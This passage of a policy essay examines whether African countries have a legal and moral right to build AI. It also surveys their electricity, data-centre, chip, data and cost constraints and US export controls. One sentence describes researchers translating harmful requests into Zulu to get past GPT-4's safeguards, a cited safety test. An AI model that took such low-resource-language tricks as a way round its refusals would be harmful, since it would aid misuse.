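- If she has only a liberty, she does nothing wrong by training it. But a competitor may undercut her, and a chip maker may decline to sell to her.
- If she has a claim against interference, others have a duty not to stop her. Tanzania's government must not ban her work without a good reason, and a foreign government must not sabotage her computers.
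- If she has a claim to help, someone owes her computing power, knowledge or money. That could be her own government, a richer state, or a company that trained its models on Swahili text. Unless a rule divides the duty among them, each can say that another should pay.

The line between withholding help and interfering isn't always clear. A chip maker that declines to sell to the engineer is withholding help, but a government that forbids a willing chip maker to sell to her seems closer to interfering, because the sale would otherwise have gone ahead.

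It also matters who holds the right. If it belongs to the Tanzanian state, the engineer may still need the state's permission.

### The legal texts

The four main legal bases for such a right say nothing about AI, so each needs some further argument to reach it.

Article 22 of the *African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights*, adopted in 1981, gives all peoples "the right to their economic, social and cultural development". States have "the duty, individually or collectively, to ensure the exercise of the right to development". *Declaration on the Right to Development*, by the law professor Surya Subedi, traces the idea to a 1972 article by the Senegalese jurist Keba M'baye. Nearly all African states have ratified the treaty, but it doesn't bind the United States or any company.

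To derive a right to develop AI from Article 22, one has to show that AI matters to a people's development and that they need to build it themselves. The second is harder to show, because a country like Malawi could improve its clinics with imported software, much as it does with imported vaccines. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights offers some support in its *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025). The study warns that countries which depend too much on imported AI become vulnerable to outside influence, and it calls local expertise "crucial". It also accepts that many Africans have basic needs that AI cannot meet. The commission's views matter because it monitors the Charter, but it released this study as a draft for public comment in April 2025, according to the legal organisation ICNL (2025).

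The Charter also obliges states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies. That provision is in an article on wealth and natural resources, so anyone using it against an AI company would first have to argue that data are such a resource.

The UN General Assembly's *1986 Declaration on the Right to Development* gives more support to a right to build AI and to receive help in doing so. Under it, every person and all peoples are "entitled to participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development, and contributing to development involves more than buying technology. States have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, and Article 4 calls international cooperation essential in giving developing countries "appropriate means and facilities". Computing power could reasonably count as one of those facilities.

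The declaration is not legally binding, and Subedi notes that it doesn't clearly specify the obligations that follow from the right. A rich state can accept that it should cooperate without accepting that it owes Tanzania any chips. The General Assembly adopted the declaration by 146 votes to 1, with eight abstentions. The United States, now home to most of the leading AI companies, cast the only vote against. In January 2020 the UN Human Rights Council published a draft treaty on the subject, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

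Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is probably the best basis for a right to build. It is part of a binding treaty, and it recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, reads this more broadly than the wording suggests, and its *General comment No. 25* (2020) includes a right to take part in science. The committee relies partly on the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which use words for participating in scientific advancement where the English text uses "share".

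The covenant also obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The committee says a state may limit the right only by law and for the general welfare, and must choose the least restrictive measure that works. It sets an especially strict test for limits on the content of research. It also says developed states should support research and training in developing countries, and that AI needs global regulation because separate national responses would leave gaps and preserve economic disparities.

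The weak step in this argument is treating model training as science. The committee's definition of science includes sharing findings and data and submitting them to peer review. A university in Dar es Salaam that published its model and methods would fit this definition well. A company that trained a commercial model in secret could say that it was applying science, but it would fit the definition badly. The committee's interpretation is influential but not binding, and the United States has signed but not ratified the covenant.

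State sovereignty supports the broadest liberty to develop AI. The UN Charter recognises "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and under the covenant's first article all peoples "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". A state has no duties under an AI treaty it hasn't joined, so it may build what it likes unless another rule of international law forbids it.

Sovereignty gives less protection against economic pressure. When Nicaragua sued the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state may not coerce another over its choice of political or economic system. But the court found that the American trade embargo broke only a treaty between the two countries, not this rule. A government that blocked chip exports to Nigeria would probably have a similar defence, unless it had promised Nigeria open trade. Sovereignty also doesn't entitle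 Nigeria to help from the country with the chips, because that country is sovereign too.

Sovereignty also does not allow a state to ignore its neighbours. In a 1949 case against Albania, the same court held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that sheltered a dangerous AI laboratory might breach this duty, but "knowingly" would be hard to apply, since even the laboratory might not know what its model could do.

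### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, combines a right to a dangerous technology with inspections. Under Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the parties' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes" and "without discrimination". This wording protects a liberty that states already had instead of creating a new one. The article also gives parties a modest claim to help, since they undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, with consideration for developing areas.

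In return, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. The inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. African governments could seek a similar bargain over AI, accepting tests of highly capable models in exchange for help and the freedom to build everything else.

They would need to settle what the bargain covered. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) explains that the nuclear treaty neither grants nor forbids uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Iran says the right covers enrichment, and many non-aligned states say each country may choose its own fuel policy. The United States says the right depends on a state keeping its promise not to seek weapons. Iran has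 enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% allowed under its 2015 agreement with world powers. After American and Israeli air strikes in February 2026, Iran submitted another paper in March insisting that the right is unconditional. Training a general-purpose model could cause the same dispute, because the same training can produce a tutor and a hacking tool.

The comparison with nuclear technology fails in other ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy in an afternoon. Large data centres are easier to find, though finding one doesn't reveal what its owner is training. Engineers can measure how far uranium is from weapons grade, but no comparable scale separates peaceful models from dangerous ones. Nuclear inspections look for states that deliberately divert nuclear material, whereas an AI developer with good intentions could lose control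 of a model or release one that criminals misuse.

The nuclear bargain is also unequal. Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and they promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Pandey argues that they have done the opposite by modernising their arsenals. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the treaty in 1991. An AI treaty with a similar cut-off date would make the lead of today's AI powers permanent, and African governments would have good reason to reject it.

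A right to a technology does not by itself provide the technology. More than fifty years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised a right to peaceful nuclear energy, Africa has one working nuclear power station, at Koeberg near Cape Town. Cost alone may explain why there are no others, but the right did not bring the funding to build them.

### Three cases

The strength of the right depends heavily on what someone wants to build. In three hypothetical cases, a Tanzanian university adapts an open-weight model to answer nurses' questions in Swahili, Nigeria's government trains a general-purpose model for schools and offices, and a rich company in Nairobi trains a frontier model and plans to release it without adequate safeguards.

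| Case | May they build it? | Must others leave them alone? | Does anyone owe them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili health model | Yes | Yes, apart from ordinary medical rules | Yes, mainly Tanzania's government and to some extent richer states |
| Nigerian national model | Yes, with safety tests | They must not coerce Nigeria, but may probably refuse to sell it chips | Perhaps, if Nigerians have had a say in the plan |
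| Frontier model without adequate safeguards | No | No, if the restriction is proportionate and applies to everyone | Only with making it safe |

The health model has the strongest case because it is research with a direct medical use, and the UN committee says states should ensure access to science, particularly where people need it for other rights such as health. Nurses and patients still need protection from bad advice. The committee accepts limits on applications to guarantee their safety and quality, so a regulator could let the university train and publish the model but require a trial before clinics used it. Requiring the university to repeat every test that applies to a new frontier model would probably break the requirement to use the least restrictive measure that works.

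Nigeria's claim to help from other governments is weaker, because they could reply that the money would do more for Nigerians if it were spent on clinics or access to existing models. Under the 1986 declaration, states have a right and a duty to make development policies for the whole population, with people's "active, free and meaningful participation". Nigeria could strengthen its claim by publishing the budget and letting parliament and likely users debate it. Other governments would have a good reason to refuse if the security services wanted to use the model to monitor critics.

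In the Nairobi case, a foreign government could demand better safeguards, or block the company's supplies until the company had them, but it could not justify bombing the data centre as the least restrictive measure. It would also have to treat a company in California the same way. People would disagree about which safeguards were adequate, and the Nairobi company would have little reason to trust a standard that its American competitors had written for themselves. A test by a body in which Kenya took part would be easier to accept.

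### Imposing risk on others

The main objection to a right to build frontier AI is that nobody has a right to impose grave risk on others. People impose small risks on each other all the time, for instance by driving, but one careless driver can harm only a limited number of people, most of those at risk also benefit from roads, and a court can make the driver pay damages. None of this would be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

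Benefits at home don't remove the problem. Suppose a model carried the same risk as the invented disease discussed earlier, an expected 10,000 deaths a year, but also saved 2,000 Kenyans a year. About five people would be expected to die for each one saved, and most of the dead would be in countries that had no say.

The development texts don't limit such risks very clearly. The 1986 declaration gives nobody a right to do anything "aimed at" violating human rights, but a reckless company has no such aim. The African Charter requires individuals to exercise their rights with regard to others' rights and collective security, but it gives the right to development to peoples rather than individuals. The UN committee's precautionary principle is more useful, because it calls for action to prevent unacceptable harm even before scientists are certain of the danger. Such harm includes threats to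 life imposed without proper consideration of people's rights. Anyone the Nairobi company endangered, whether in Kenya, America or elsewhere, could appeal to this principle, and the nurse in Kumasi could use it against a company in San Francisco.

People who want African countries to build their own AI can reply that early developers faced no such limits. The companies that now lead trained their first large models before laws such as California's 2025 act existed. If strict rules begin only once those companies have models, customers and data centres, newcomers will face restrictions that the leaders avoided. Poorer countries make a similar argument about climate change, since richer countries grew by burning coal before anyone limited emissions.

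A limit on total risk can favour the companies that came first. Suppose the world would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI companies together cause a catastrophe, and ten companies already use up that limit by adding 1 in 10,000 each. A newcomer in Nairobi would push the total over the limit even if its model were just as safe as theirs. Excluding only the newcomer would be unfair, but admitting it without any other change would increase the danger to everyone, including Kenyans. If all eleven companies cut their risk to 1 in 11,000, the total would stay within the limit.

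So the fairness argument is a good reason to tighten the rules for established companies, but not to let newcomers take more risk. It can also support a claim to assistance. Just Security reports that companies gather text in Wolof, Oromo, Igbo and Swahili to train models that they sell back to African markets. If so, the people who speak and write these languages have some claim to a share of the benefits, perhaps as money or computing time. But it would be wrong to compensate them by making a farmer in Bolivia, who took nothing from them, bear the risk of an unsafe Kenyan model.

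Many newcomers would need no exemption if the strictest rules applied only to models above a certain level of dangerous ability. The Swahili health model would fall well below that level, and the Nigerian model might too.

### Governments and peoples

Another objection is that a right to develop AI would strengthen governments at their citizens' expense. AI4D's *AI Sovereignty in Africa* (2025), by researchers at a Ghanaian university, defines AI sovereignty as a nation's capacity to create, develop and govern AI independently. It makes safety and inclusion part of this goal, but a government could meet the definition with a model that its citizens never asked for and cannot challenge.

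Barrett (2026), in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, argues for locally owned AI but takes this danger seriously. She cites the philosopher Paulin Hountondji, who argued that African governments concentrated power after independence, weakened civil society and ignored most people's practical needs. Barrett wants developers to answer to the people who supply the data and use the systems. If a community doesn't want a technology, its members should still be able to take part in society equally. As an example of a better approach, she gives Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages. It discourages "parachute research", in which outsiders study a community and leave it with little benefit. Barrett acknowledges that class affects which Africans have the technical skills and political contacts to shape AI, so local ownership could still leave most people out.

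In 2009, the African Commission decided that Kenya had violated the right to development, among other rights, by evicting the Endorois, a herding community, to create a game reserve. Consultation had been so poor that many Endorois expected to be allowed back onto the land, and some families didn't leave until 1986. The commission treated the right as covering both how development happens and what it achieves. Kamga, a legal scholar, argues that, unlike earlier cases, the decision made clear how much participation the right requires and how courts could enforce it.

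By the same reasoning, a government that cleared herders' land for a data centre without consulting them could violate the right it claimed to be exercising. This is a good legal reply to the objection, but it is less reassuring in practice, because the commission depends on governments to carry out its decisions, and Kenya has been slow to carry out this one.

### Whether "development" is too vague

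Ugwumba argues in *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, an essay published by Oxford's law faculty in April 2026, that a regulatory concept should sort cases, guide the design of institutions and provide a way to judge results, and that "development" does none of these. Just Security's article makes the same argument in much the same words, so the two shouldn't count as independent support.

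Ugwumba's best evidence is that policymakers use the word "sovereignty" to support opposite positions. In its strategy, the African Union asks foreign partners to speed up the use of AI for development but warns that foreign AI may undermine sovereignty. Zimbabwe promises both "computational sovereignty" and alliances with foreign technology companies in its strategy. Nigeria's strategy lists Google and Microsoft as "Platform Enablers" and has no category for companies that the state must regulate.

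He finds the same problem in intellectual property. The World Intellectual Property Organization adopted a development agenda, and independent reviewers later found that its effects "could not be determined". South Africa has been trying to reform its copyright law since 2015, partly so that blind people can get books in formats they can use. The United States threatened to withdraw $2.38 billion in trade preferences over the reform bill. Those preferences also exist to promote development, so both sides could invoke development in the dispute.

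Subedi raises another concern, that every country is developing in some sense. Under the 1986 declaration all peoples have the right, so an American company could argue that limits on its models hold back Americans' development. Subedi says most people think the right mainly concerns developing countries, but the definition in Article 1 isn't limited to them.

Defenders of the right can reply that broad legal ideas often become precise through use. The Endorois decision turned "development" into questions a court can answer, such as whether officials consulted the community and whether the community benefited. "Safety" is also vague, and regulators make it usable by writing detailed rules. Ngang goes further and defends the right as a practical model of government for Africa that would entitle poor people to better living standards.

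This reply works better for a right than for a regulation. Judges can decide what a right means after somebody complains, but a company needs to know in advance what it must do. So Ugwumba is right that a rule for companies should name a specific duty. He suggests requiring companies to apply the same minimum wage to outsourced AI workers as to workers in equivalent domestic jobs, or to store data in the country.

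A rule that is easy to check can still be a bad rule. For example, a requirement to store data locally might give Rwanda more control over foreign companies, but it could also stop a Rwandan start-up from renting cheaper servers abroad. To decide whether the rule is worth having, officials would need some idea of what development they want and for whom.

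## What African countries can build now

After officials decide what kind of development they want, they need to know what their country can build. Domestic capability means the people, data, computing power and institutions that let a country build, adapt, test and run AI. It comes in layers, from electricity at the bottom to applications and testing at the top, and a country can be strong in one layer and weak in another.

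### Electricity

In sub-Saharan Africa, 563 million people had no electricity in 2024, according to ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, part of a progress report by the World Bank and other agencies. Just 5% of people in South Sudan had electricity, 13% in Chad and 16% in Malawi, while everyone in Mauritius and Seychelles did. The number without electricity may have fallen since then. *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025* (Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues, 2026) reports a record year for new connections.

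Household access to electricity is a poor guide to where data centres can be built. Nigeria has 87 million people without power, more than any other country. Yet most African data centres are in Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Egypt, according to *The megawatt and the token* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. *Building data centers for Africa’s unique market dynamics* (2025), written for the consultancy McKinsey by Jayaram, Bennici and colleagues, reports that businesses in some African countries have up to 33 power cuts a month. But a data centre needs one dependable supply, and its owner can build that supply privately.

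The two firms disagree about how much the price of electricity affects the price of AI. Baker McKenzie argues that it sets a large part of it. Jayaram and colleagues put electricity at 5 to 15% of what the largest customers pay, with servers and chips making up most of the rest. If they are right, cutting the electricity price by a third would save such a customer 5% at most, and lower import duties on equipment would help more. Both firms agree that a data centre can't run without reliable power.

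### The "less than 1%" figure

Articles on African AI very often say that the continent has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, which the industry measures by how many megawatts (MW) the computers can draw. The claim dates back to at least 2021, when Knight Frank's *Data centres are a growing investment opportunity in Africa* credited it to Xalam Analytics, a research firm. Xalam's managing partner, Guy Zibi, repeated it in 2026 and put the continent's live capacity at 500 to 600 MW, according to *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026).

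A 2026 report by the Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at 0.6%. It counted 360 MW in active use, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*. The same article gives the world's active capacity as 5.5 gigawatts (5,500 MW), which would make Africa's share 6.5%. The decimal point may be misplaced, since a world total of 55 gigawatts would make the share 0.65%. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* reports an International Finance Corporation estimate that Africa's 500 MW is 1% of world capacity, which also implies a world total of about 50 gigawatts.

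Electricity use provides a check that doesn't depend on the industry's counts. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centres used less than one kilowatt-hour per African in 2024. For about 1.5 billion people, that comes to less than 0.4% of the 415 billion kilowatt-hours that data centres used worldwide. The claim therefore holds up, allowing for the corporation's rounding.

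The continental figure is less useful as a measure of AI, because most data centres store files and run ordinary software. Zibi's estimate of Africa's share of AI computing is much lower, at about 0.2% of the world's total. The continental figure also doesn't show how far ahead South Africa is. The country's largest operator alone had about 190 MW in early 2026, and the IEA expects data-centre electricity use per person in South Africa to be over 15 times the African average in 2030.

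More buildings wouldn't necessarily help either. Outside South Africa, only about a third of the capacity companies have built is live or fully fitted out, according to *Africa's Data Centre Capacity Lags Global Growth Despite Surge in Investment* (Wolfenden, 2026). The association expects African capacity to triple by 2030 while the world's quadruples. It says Africa's share will stay about the same, but those growth rates would reduce it from 0.6% to 0.45%.

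### Chips

AI chips are in short supply, even though many buildings stand partly empty. Developers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, opened a computing centre with Nvidia chips in Cape Town in 2026. It has more than 2,000 GPUs, and Cassava's facilities filled up sooner than the company expected, according to Bannier's *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*.

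IT-Online's *Cassava, Mauritius Telecom sign MoU on AI services and education in Africa* (2026) calls the centre Africa's most powerful supercomputer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If each Cape Town GPU did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, which is realistic for a recent Nvidia chip, 2,000 of them would need more than nine months to do the same, leaving Cassava no capacity for other customers.

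Planned computing capacity is much larger than what exists. Cassava hopes to have 40,000 GPUs across Africa by 2030, but its second South African centre, in Johannesburg, has no confirmed opening date. An earlier plan for 12,000 GPUs in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco would cost up to $720 million, according to The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries*. That is up to $60,000 per GPU, including supporting equipment. At the same rate, 40,000 GPUs would cost up to $2.4 billion.

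Smaller projects are under way too. ITWeb's *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* describes a South African partnership that also has given no start date. Counting announced chips as working ones overstates what African developers can use.

### Data and people

Volunteers have done much of the work on African-language data. In 2021 the Masakhane network published MasakhaNER, a collection of news text in ten languages, in which speakers had marked the names of people, places and organisations. A second version covered twenty languages, and the researchers used it to test how well a program trained on one language recognised names in another. For African languages, training on a well-chosen language, often a related African one, beat training on English by an average of 14 points out of 100. A country may therefore benefit from its neighbour's data as well as its own.

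Speech costs more to collect than text. The African Next Voices project recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant, equal to roughly $240 per recorded hour, helped fund the work. Most African languages have no comparable collection of recordings.

Publishing such data helps Google as much as it helps a start-up in Johannesburg. *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) describes the tension between making data open and letting the communities that supplied it keep some control. Charging foreign companies while letting African developers use the data for free would ease the tension, though someone would have to detect and sue the companies that didn't pay.

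Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tunisia have some of Africa's best-known groups of AI practitioners. The most quoted figure about the continent's practitioners is that only 5% had the computing power they needed. The UN Development Programme reported it in 2024, from a survey by the African data-science platform Zindi. The survey reached people who already used Zindi, so it can't show how many practitioners there are.

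The usual policy is to train more AI specialists. The Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* calls this the "skills fix" and argues that skills alone don't change a country's position if foreign firms still own the platforms and control the data. For example, two Tunisians founded InstaDeep in Tunis, and it became one of the most successful AI firms to come out of Africa. Tunisia had the skills, but the German company BioNTech bought InstaDeep in 2023 and now decides what it works on.

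### What it costs to build a model

Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token it reads. The table applies this rule of thumb to three African models, assuming that each model reads its training text once and that each GPU performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The GPT-4 row uses Epoch AI's estimate instead of the rule.

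| Model | Parameters | Tokens in training | GPU hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InkubaLM, from scratch | 0.4 billion | 2.4 billion | 4 | $12 |
| N-ATLaS, adapted from Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion | about 0.4 billion | 13 | $40 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B, adapted from a Chinese model | 14 billion | 26 billion | 1,500 | $4,500 |
| GPT-4, from scratch | – | – | 14 million | $42 million |

The largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to an Epoch AI projection in Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*. Cassava's whole plan for five countries would cost less than one such run.

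The small figures are too low for a government to use as budgets, because teams repeat failed runs and computing costs less than people or data for a model of this kind. Five engineers earning $30,000 each would cost $150,000 a year, and 1,000 hours of new speech data would cost $240,000 at the rate above. For a frontier model, the computing alone would cost more than almost any African research budget.

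InkubaLM, which the South African company Lelapa AI released in 2024, was built from scratch but was still the cheapest of these models, because it is tiny by current standards. It covers Hausa, Swahili, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Yoruba, with some English and French. In Lelapa's own tests, it classified the sentiment of texts better than many larger models and came close to some of them in translation and answering questions. But the tests compared it only with other open models of the time, and a good sentiment score doesn't show that a model can advise a nurse.

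Most later African models build on models developed by others. N-ATLaS, which Nigeria's government launched with the Lagos company Awarri in 2025, handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. AfriqueQwen adapts Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to twenty African languages. Adapting a model makes sense because its original developers have already paid for its general knowledge, but the result may not be good enough. In the Igbo culture test discussed earlier, AfriqueQwen 14B scored well below an ordinary Google model.

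### Applications and testing

Many African start-ups build on foreign models without adapting them. The news site TechCabal analysed 207 African AI companies and found that those founded in 2024 and 2025 cluster in software, business intelligence, finance and education. In these fields, a company can add its own interface and data to a general model. Villpress, which cites the analysis, points out that each founder's choice is sensible but that thousands of such choices leave the companies dependent on the same few suppliers.

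Mauritius shows what a country of 1.3 million people can do at this layer without having trained a frontier model. Its main telecoms company, Mauritius Telecom, runs an AI education platform called myt Learn in Mauritian schools. In November 2026 the company signed an agreement with Cassava to get more computing power and to explore selling the platform elsewhere in Africa.

Testing needs even less equipment. Orembo argues that countries that cannot evaluate imported systems remain dependent on evidence produced elsewhere. Kenya is still among them, despite its seat in the international network of testing bodies. In the 2023 experiment that Lemofouet and colleagues cited, researchers at Brown University in Rhode Island used machine translation to put harmful requests to GPT-4 in Zulu and other languages. They needed an internet connection and paid access to the model. A university in Durban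 could have done the same work, with the advantage of having Zulu speakers to read the answers.

### Strategies that admit dependence

Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya and South Africa all admit in their AI strategies that they rely too heavily on Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, according to iAfrica's summary of *Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an article for the news site Rest of World. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya call this dependence a threat to security and sovereignty. iAfrica describes the strategies as drafts, but the Global Center on AI Governance's *African countries are racing to create AI strategies* lists Kenya's strategy and the second edition of Egypt's as published.

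South Africa, which has more data centres than any other African country, withdrew its draft in April 2026. Officials had used AI tools to help write it, and the tools had invented some of the sources it cited. The withdrawal doesn't discredit the draft's conclusion about dependence, which three other governments had also reached. But the government published the draft without anyone checking its references, a weakness that more GPUs would not fix.

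### Who controls what

AI sovereignty means effective control over the AI a country depends on, and owning the equipment is only one way to get that control. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in Luxembourg, in what Jayaram and colleagues call a data embassy, and Estonian law governs what is inside. If an American cloud company ran a data centre in Lagos, the building would be in Nigeria, but the company would make many of the decisions in Seattle. Governments can compare arrangements by asking what they would still have if their partner left.

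Cassava Technologies' data centre would leave Africa with the most if foreign suppliers withdrew, because its chips are already in South Africa. A customer running an open-weight model on them could continue until the equipment wore out, even if Nvidia stopped selling tomorrow. In *Cassava scales African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, the company promises "sovereign AI factories" that keep intelligence within borders. But TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour* reports that Nvidia has become a shareholder in Cassava, and that Cassava's platform also offers models from Anthropic and Google. A bank that uses one of those models through Cassava still depends on the company that made it. A Kenyan ministry that stores its data in Cape Town keeps them in Africa but outside Kenya.

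Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya in May 2024. G42 and its partners would build a data centre powered by geothermal steam at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, and Microsoft would run its cloud services there. Kenya would have supplied the land and energy but would not have controlled the chips or software. The project has stalled. Its size was always going to make it difficult, because G42 planned to start at 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt, while Kenya's peak electricity demand is about 2.4 gigawatts. Kenya can still bargain with its steam, because no company can move it to another country. It could ask the next investor to reserve some of the computing power for Kenyan universities.

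Rwanda and Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum in February 2026 covering health, education and public services. Anthropic provides its Claude models, training and credits that pay for some of the use, and Rwandan government developers write the software. The agreement does not involve building a model. If the partnership ended, Rwanda would keep its trained staff and their programs but not the model those programs use. How much that mattered would depend on how easily the developers could switch to another model. Rwanda could find out in advance by running each important service on a second model for a day and checking whether it still gave nurses and teachers sound answers.

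Rwanda therefore has the least control over the technology, but it also risks the least money, because it won't be left with outdated chips if its needs change in 2028.

### Whether open weights give enough independence

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can raise its price or switch it off. *An Open Door*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, examines how open models could lower the barrier to entry for developing countries. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa’s Digital Economy* (2025) reports that speakers from Meta, Germany's development agency and African Union bodies agreed at a June 2025 forum that open-source AI was a significant opportunity for Africa, partly because it gives young entrepreneurs free tools they could not otherwise afford. Meta has an interest in this view because it wants people to build on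 its models.

The Brookings essay discusses a related hope, that shared models will let African countries take part in AI safety as equals. It calls any form of model-sharing "open-access AI". Two of its premises make that hope harder to sustain, namely that AI takes a lot of resources and that African countries are particularly vulnerable to its harms, especially as models become more capable.

Running a downloaded model means paying for chips, electricity and engineers every month. The model also becomes outdated. Nigeria can keep using N-ATLaS, but Meta decides whether to release a better Llama for it to adapt next, and under what licence. A government could reduce its dependence on one developer by keeping its training data in a form that works with any model, so it could switch from an American model to a Chinese or French one.

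A ministry that runs its own copy of a model must watch for abuse and repair faults itself, while a company that runs a model can do this for all its users at once. Adapting the model can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and criminals can download it as easily as the ministry can. Having the weights also isn't enough to explain a model's behaviour. Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024) notes that transparency and reproducibility require more than releasing the weights. A tester in Kampala can measure how often a model gives bad advice about malaria, but may be unable to find out which training text caused it.

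Despite these objections, open weights are clearly better than rented models for independent testing. A tester can examine an open model's internal workings, rerun a test on exactly the same version and publish the result without asking anyone's permission. But open weights are enough for a country to run public services independently only if it can also pay for the chips and the people.

### When buying is better

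The Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* accepts that data centres could strengthen the continent's digital capabilities but warns that they compete with immediate public needs. The 1,000 clinics in the earlier example hold a million consultations a month between them. If each consultation uses 3,000 tokens, the monthly total is 3 billion. Baker McKenzie puts the typical price at $2.50 per million tokens, so a ministry would pay $7,500 a month for access to a commercial model. The firm expects prices to rise by 30 to 50%, which would bring the monthly bill to $11,250 at most.

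Running a large open-weight model on a rented server with eight GPUs, at $3 an hour each, would cost about $17,500 a month. Buying tokens from a provider is cheaper until the clinics' use more than doubles. A smaller model on two GPUs would cost only about $4,400 a month, but smaller models did worst in the African-language safety tests by Azime and colleagues. A ministry that chose the small model for independence would save about $3,100 a month compared with buying tokens, but its patients might get less safe answers.

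Buying makes most sense when the supplier is easy to replace and an interruption would be tolerable. A school that loses its AI tutor for a week can go back to textbooks. But if a population register or payment system depends on a foreign company, that company's mistake or its government's sanctions could stop people from voting or buying food. A state has good reason to insist on local control of such systems, even at a higher price. For systems that fall between these cases, much depends on the contract. A government can encrypt its data and hold the keys itself, forbid the supplier to train on the data, and demand notice before a model changes.

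The strongest argument against always buying the cheaper service is that doing so may keep local services expensive. Data centres in Nairobi or Lagos stay partly empty because customers send their work abroad, and with few customers to share the costs, they struggle to lower prices. Zibi says "when governments localize workloads, infrastructure follows". Governments could test this by first moving payrolls and tax records, which need reliable storage but no advanced chips, to local centres. They could keep renting foreign models for the clinics until a local model did as well in the same tests.

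## Common safety rules and local capability

African developers would be short of chips, money and customers even without government safety rules. How much the rules add to these difficulties depends on what triggers them and whether African projects ever meet those conditions. Some of the most criticised rules haven't taken effect yet, and the United States repealed another without enforcing it.

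### American chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips mainly to keep computing power from China and other rivals. One government imposes these security controls on others, so they aren't common safety rules in the usual sense, but they limit African computing more directly than any safety test does.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and put most of Africa in the middle one, according to ITWeb Africa. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains that the rule would cap some countries' imports through 2027 at the computing power of nearly 50,000 H100s each, the H100 being a widely used Nvidia chip. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not count towards the cap and would need no licence. Large American cloud companies could get an exemption.

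Few African projects would have reached the cap. Cassava's plan for 12,000 GPUs in five countries would have fitted under it even if each newer chip counted as three H100s. A project in Uganda might have been an exception. iAfrica's *East Africa Moves to Coordinate AI Strategy With Regional Fund* (2026) describes a 100-megawatt AI data centre that a consortium is developing at the Karuma hydropower plant. If each H100 used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site could power about 70,000 of them. A Ugandan company would have needed special permission to install that many, but an American cloud company with an exemption would not.

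Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that the rule would make chips artificially scarce in about 150 countries and let a few American companies distribute them. The objection was fair for large data centres, but the rule never had that effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The rule was still legally in force a year later, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) pointed out, and the Commerce Department repealed it in November 2026.

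The department's new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a company from a restricted country with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100s. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the restricted countries, which are China and others under American arms embargoes. Eight are African: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe. The United States normally refuses direct sales of these chips to all eight.

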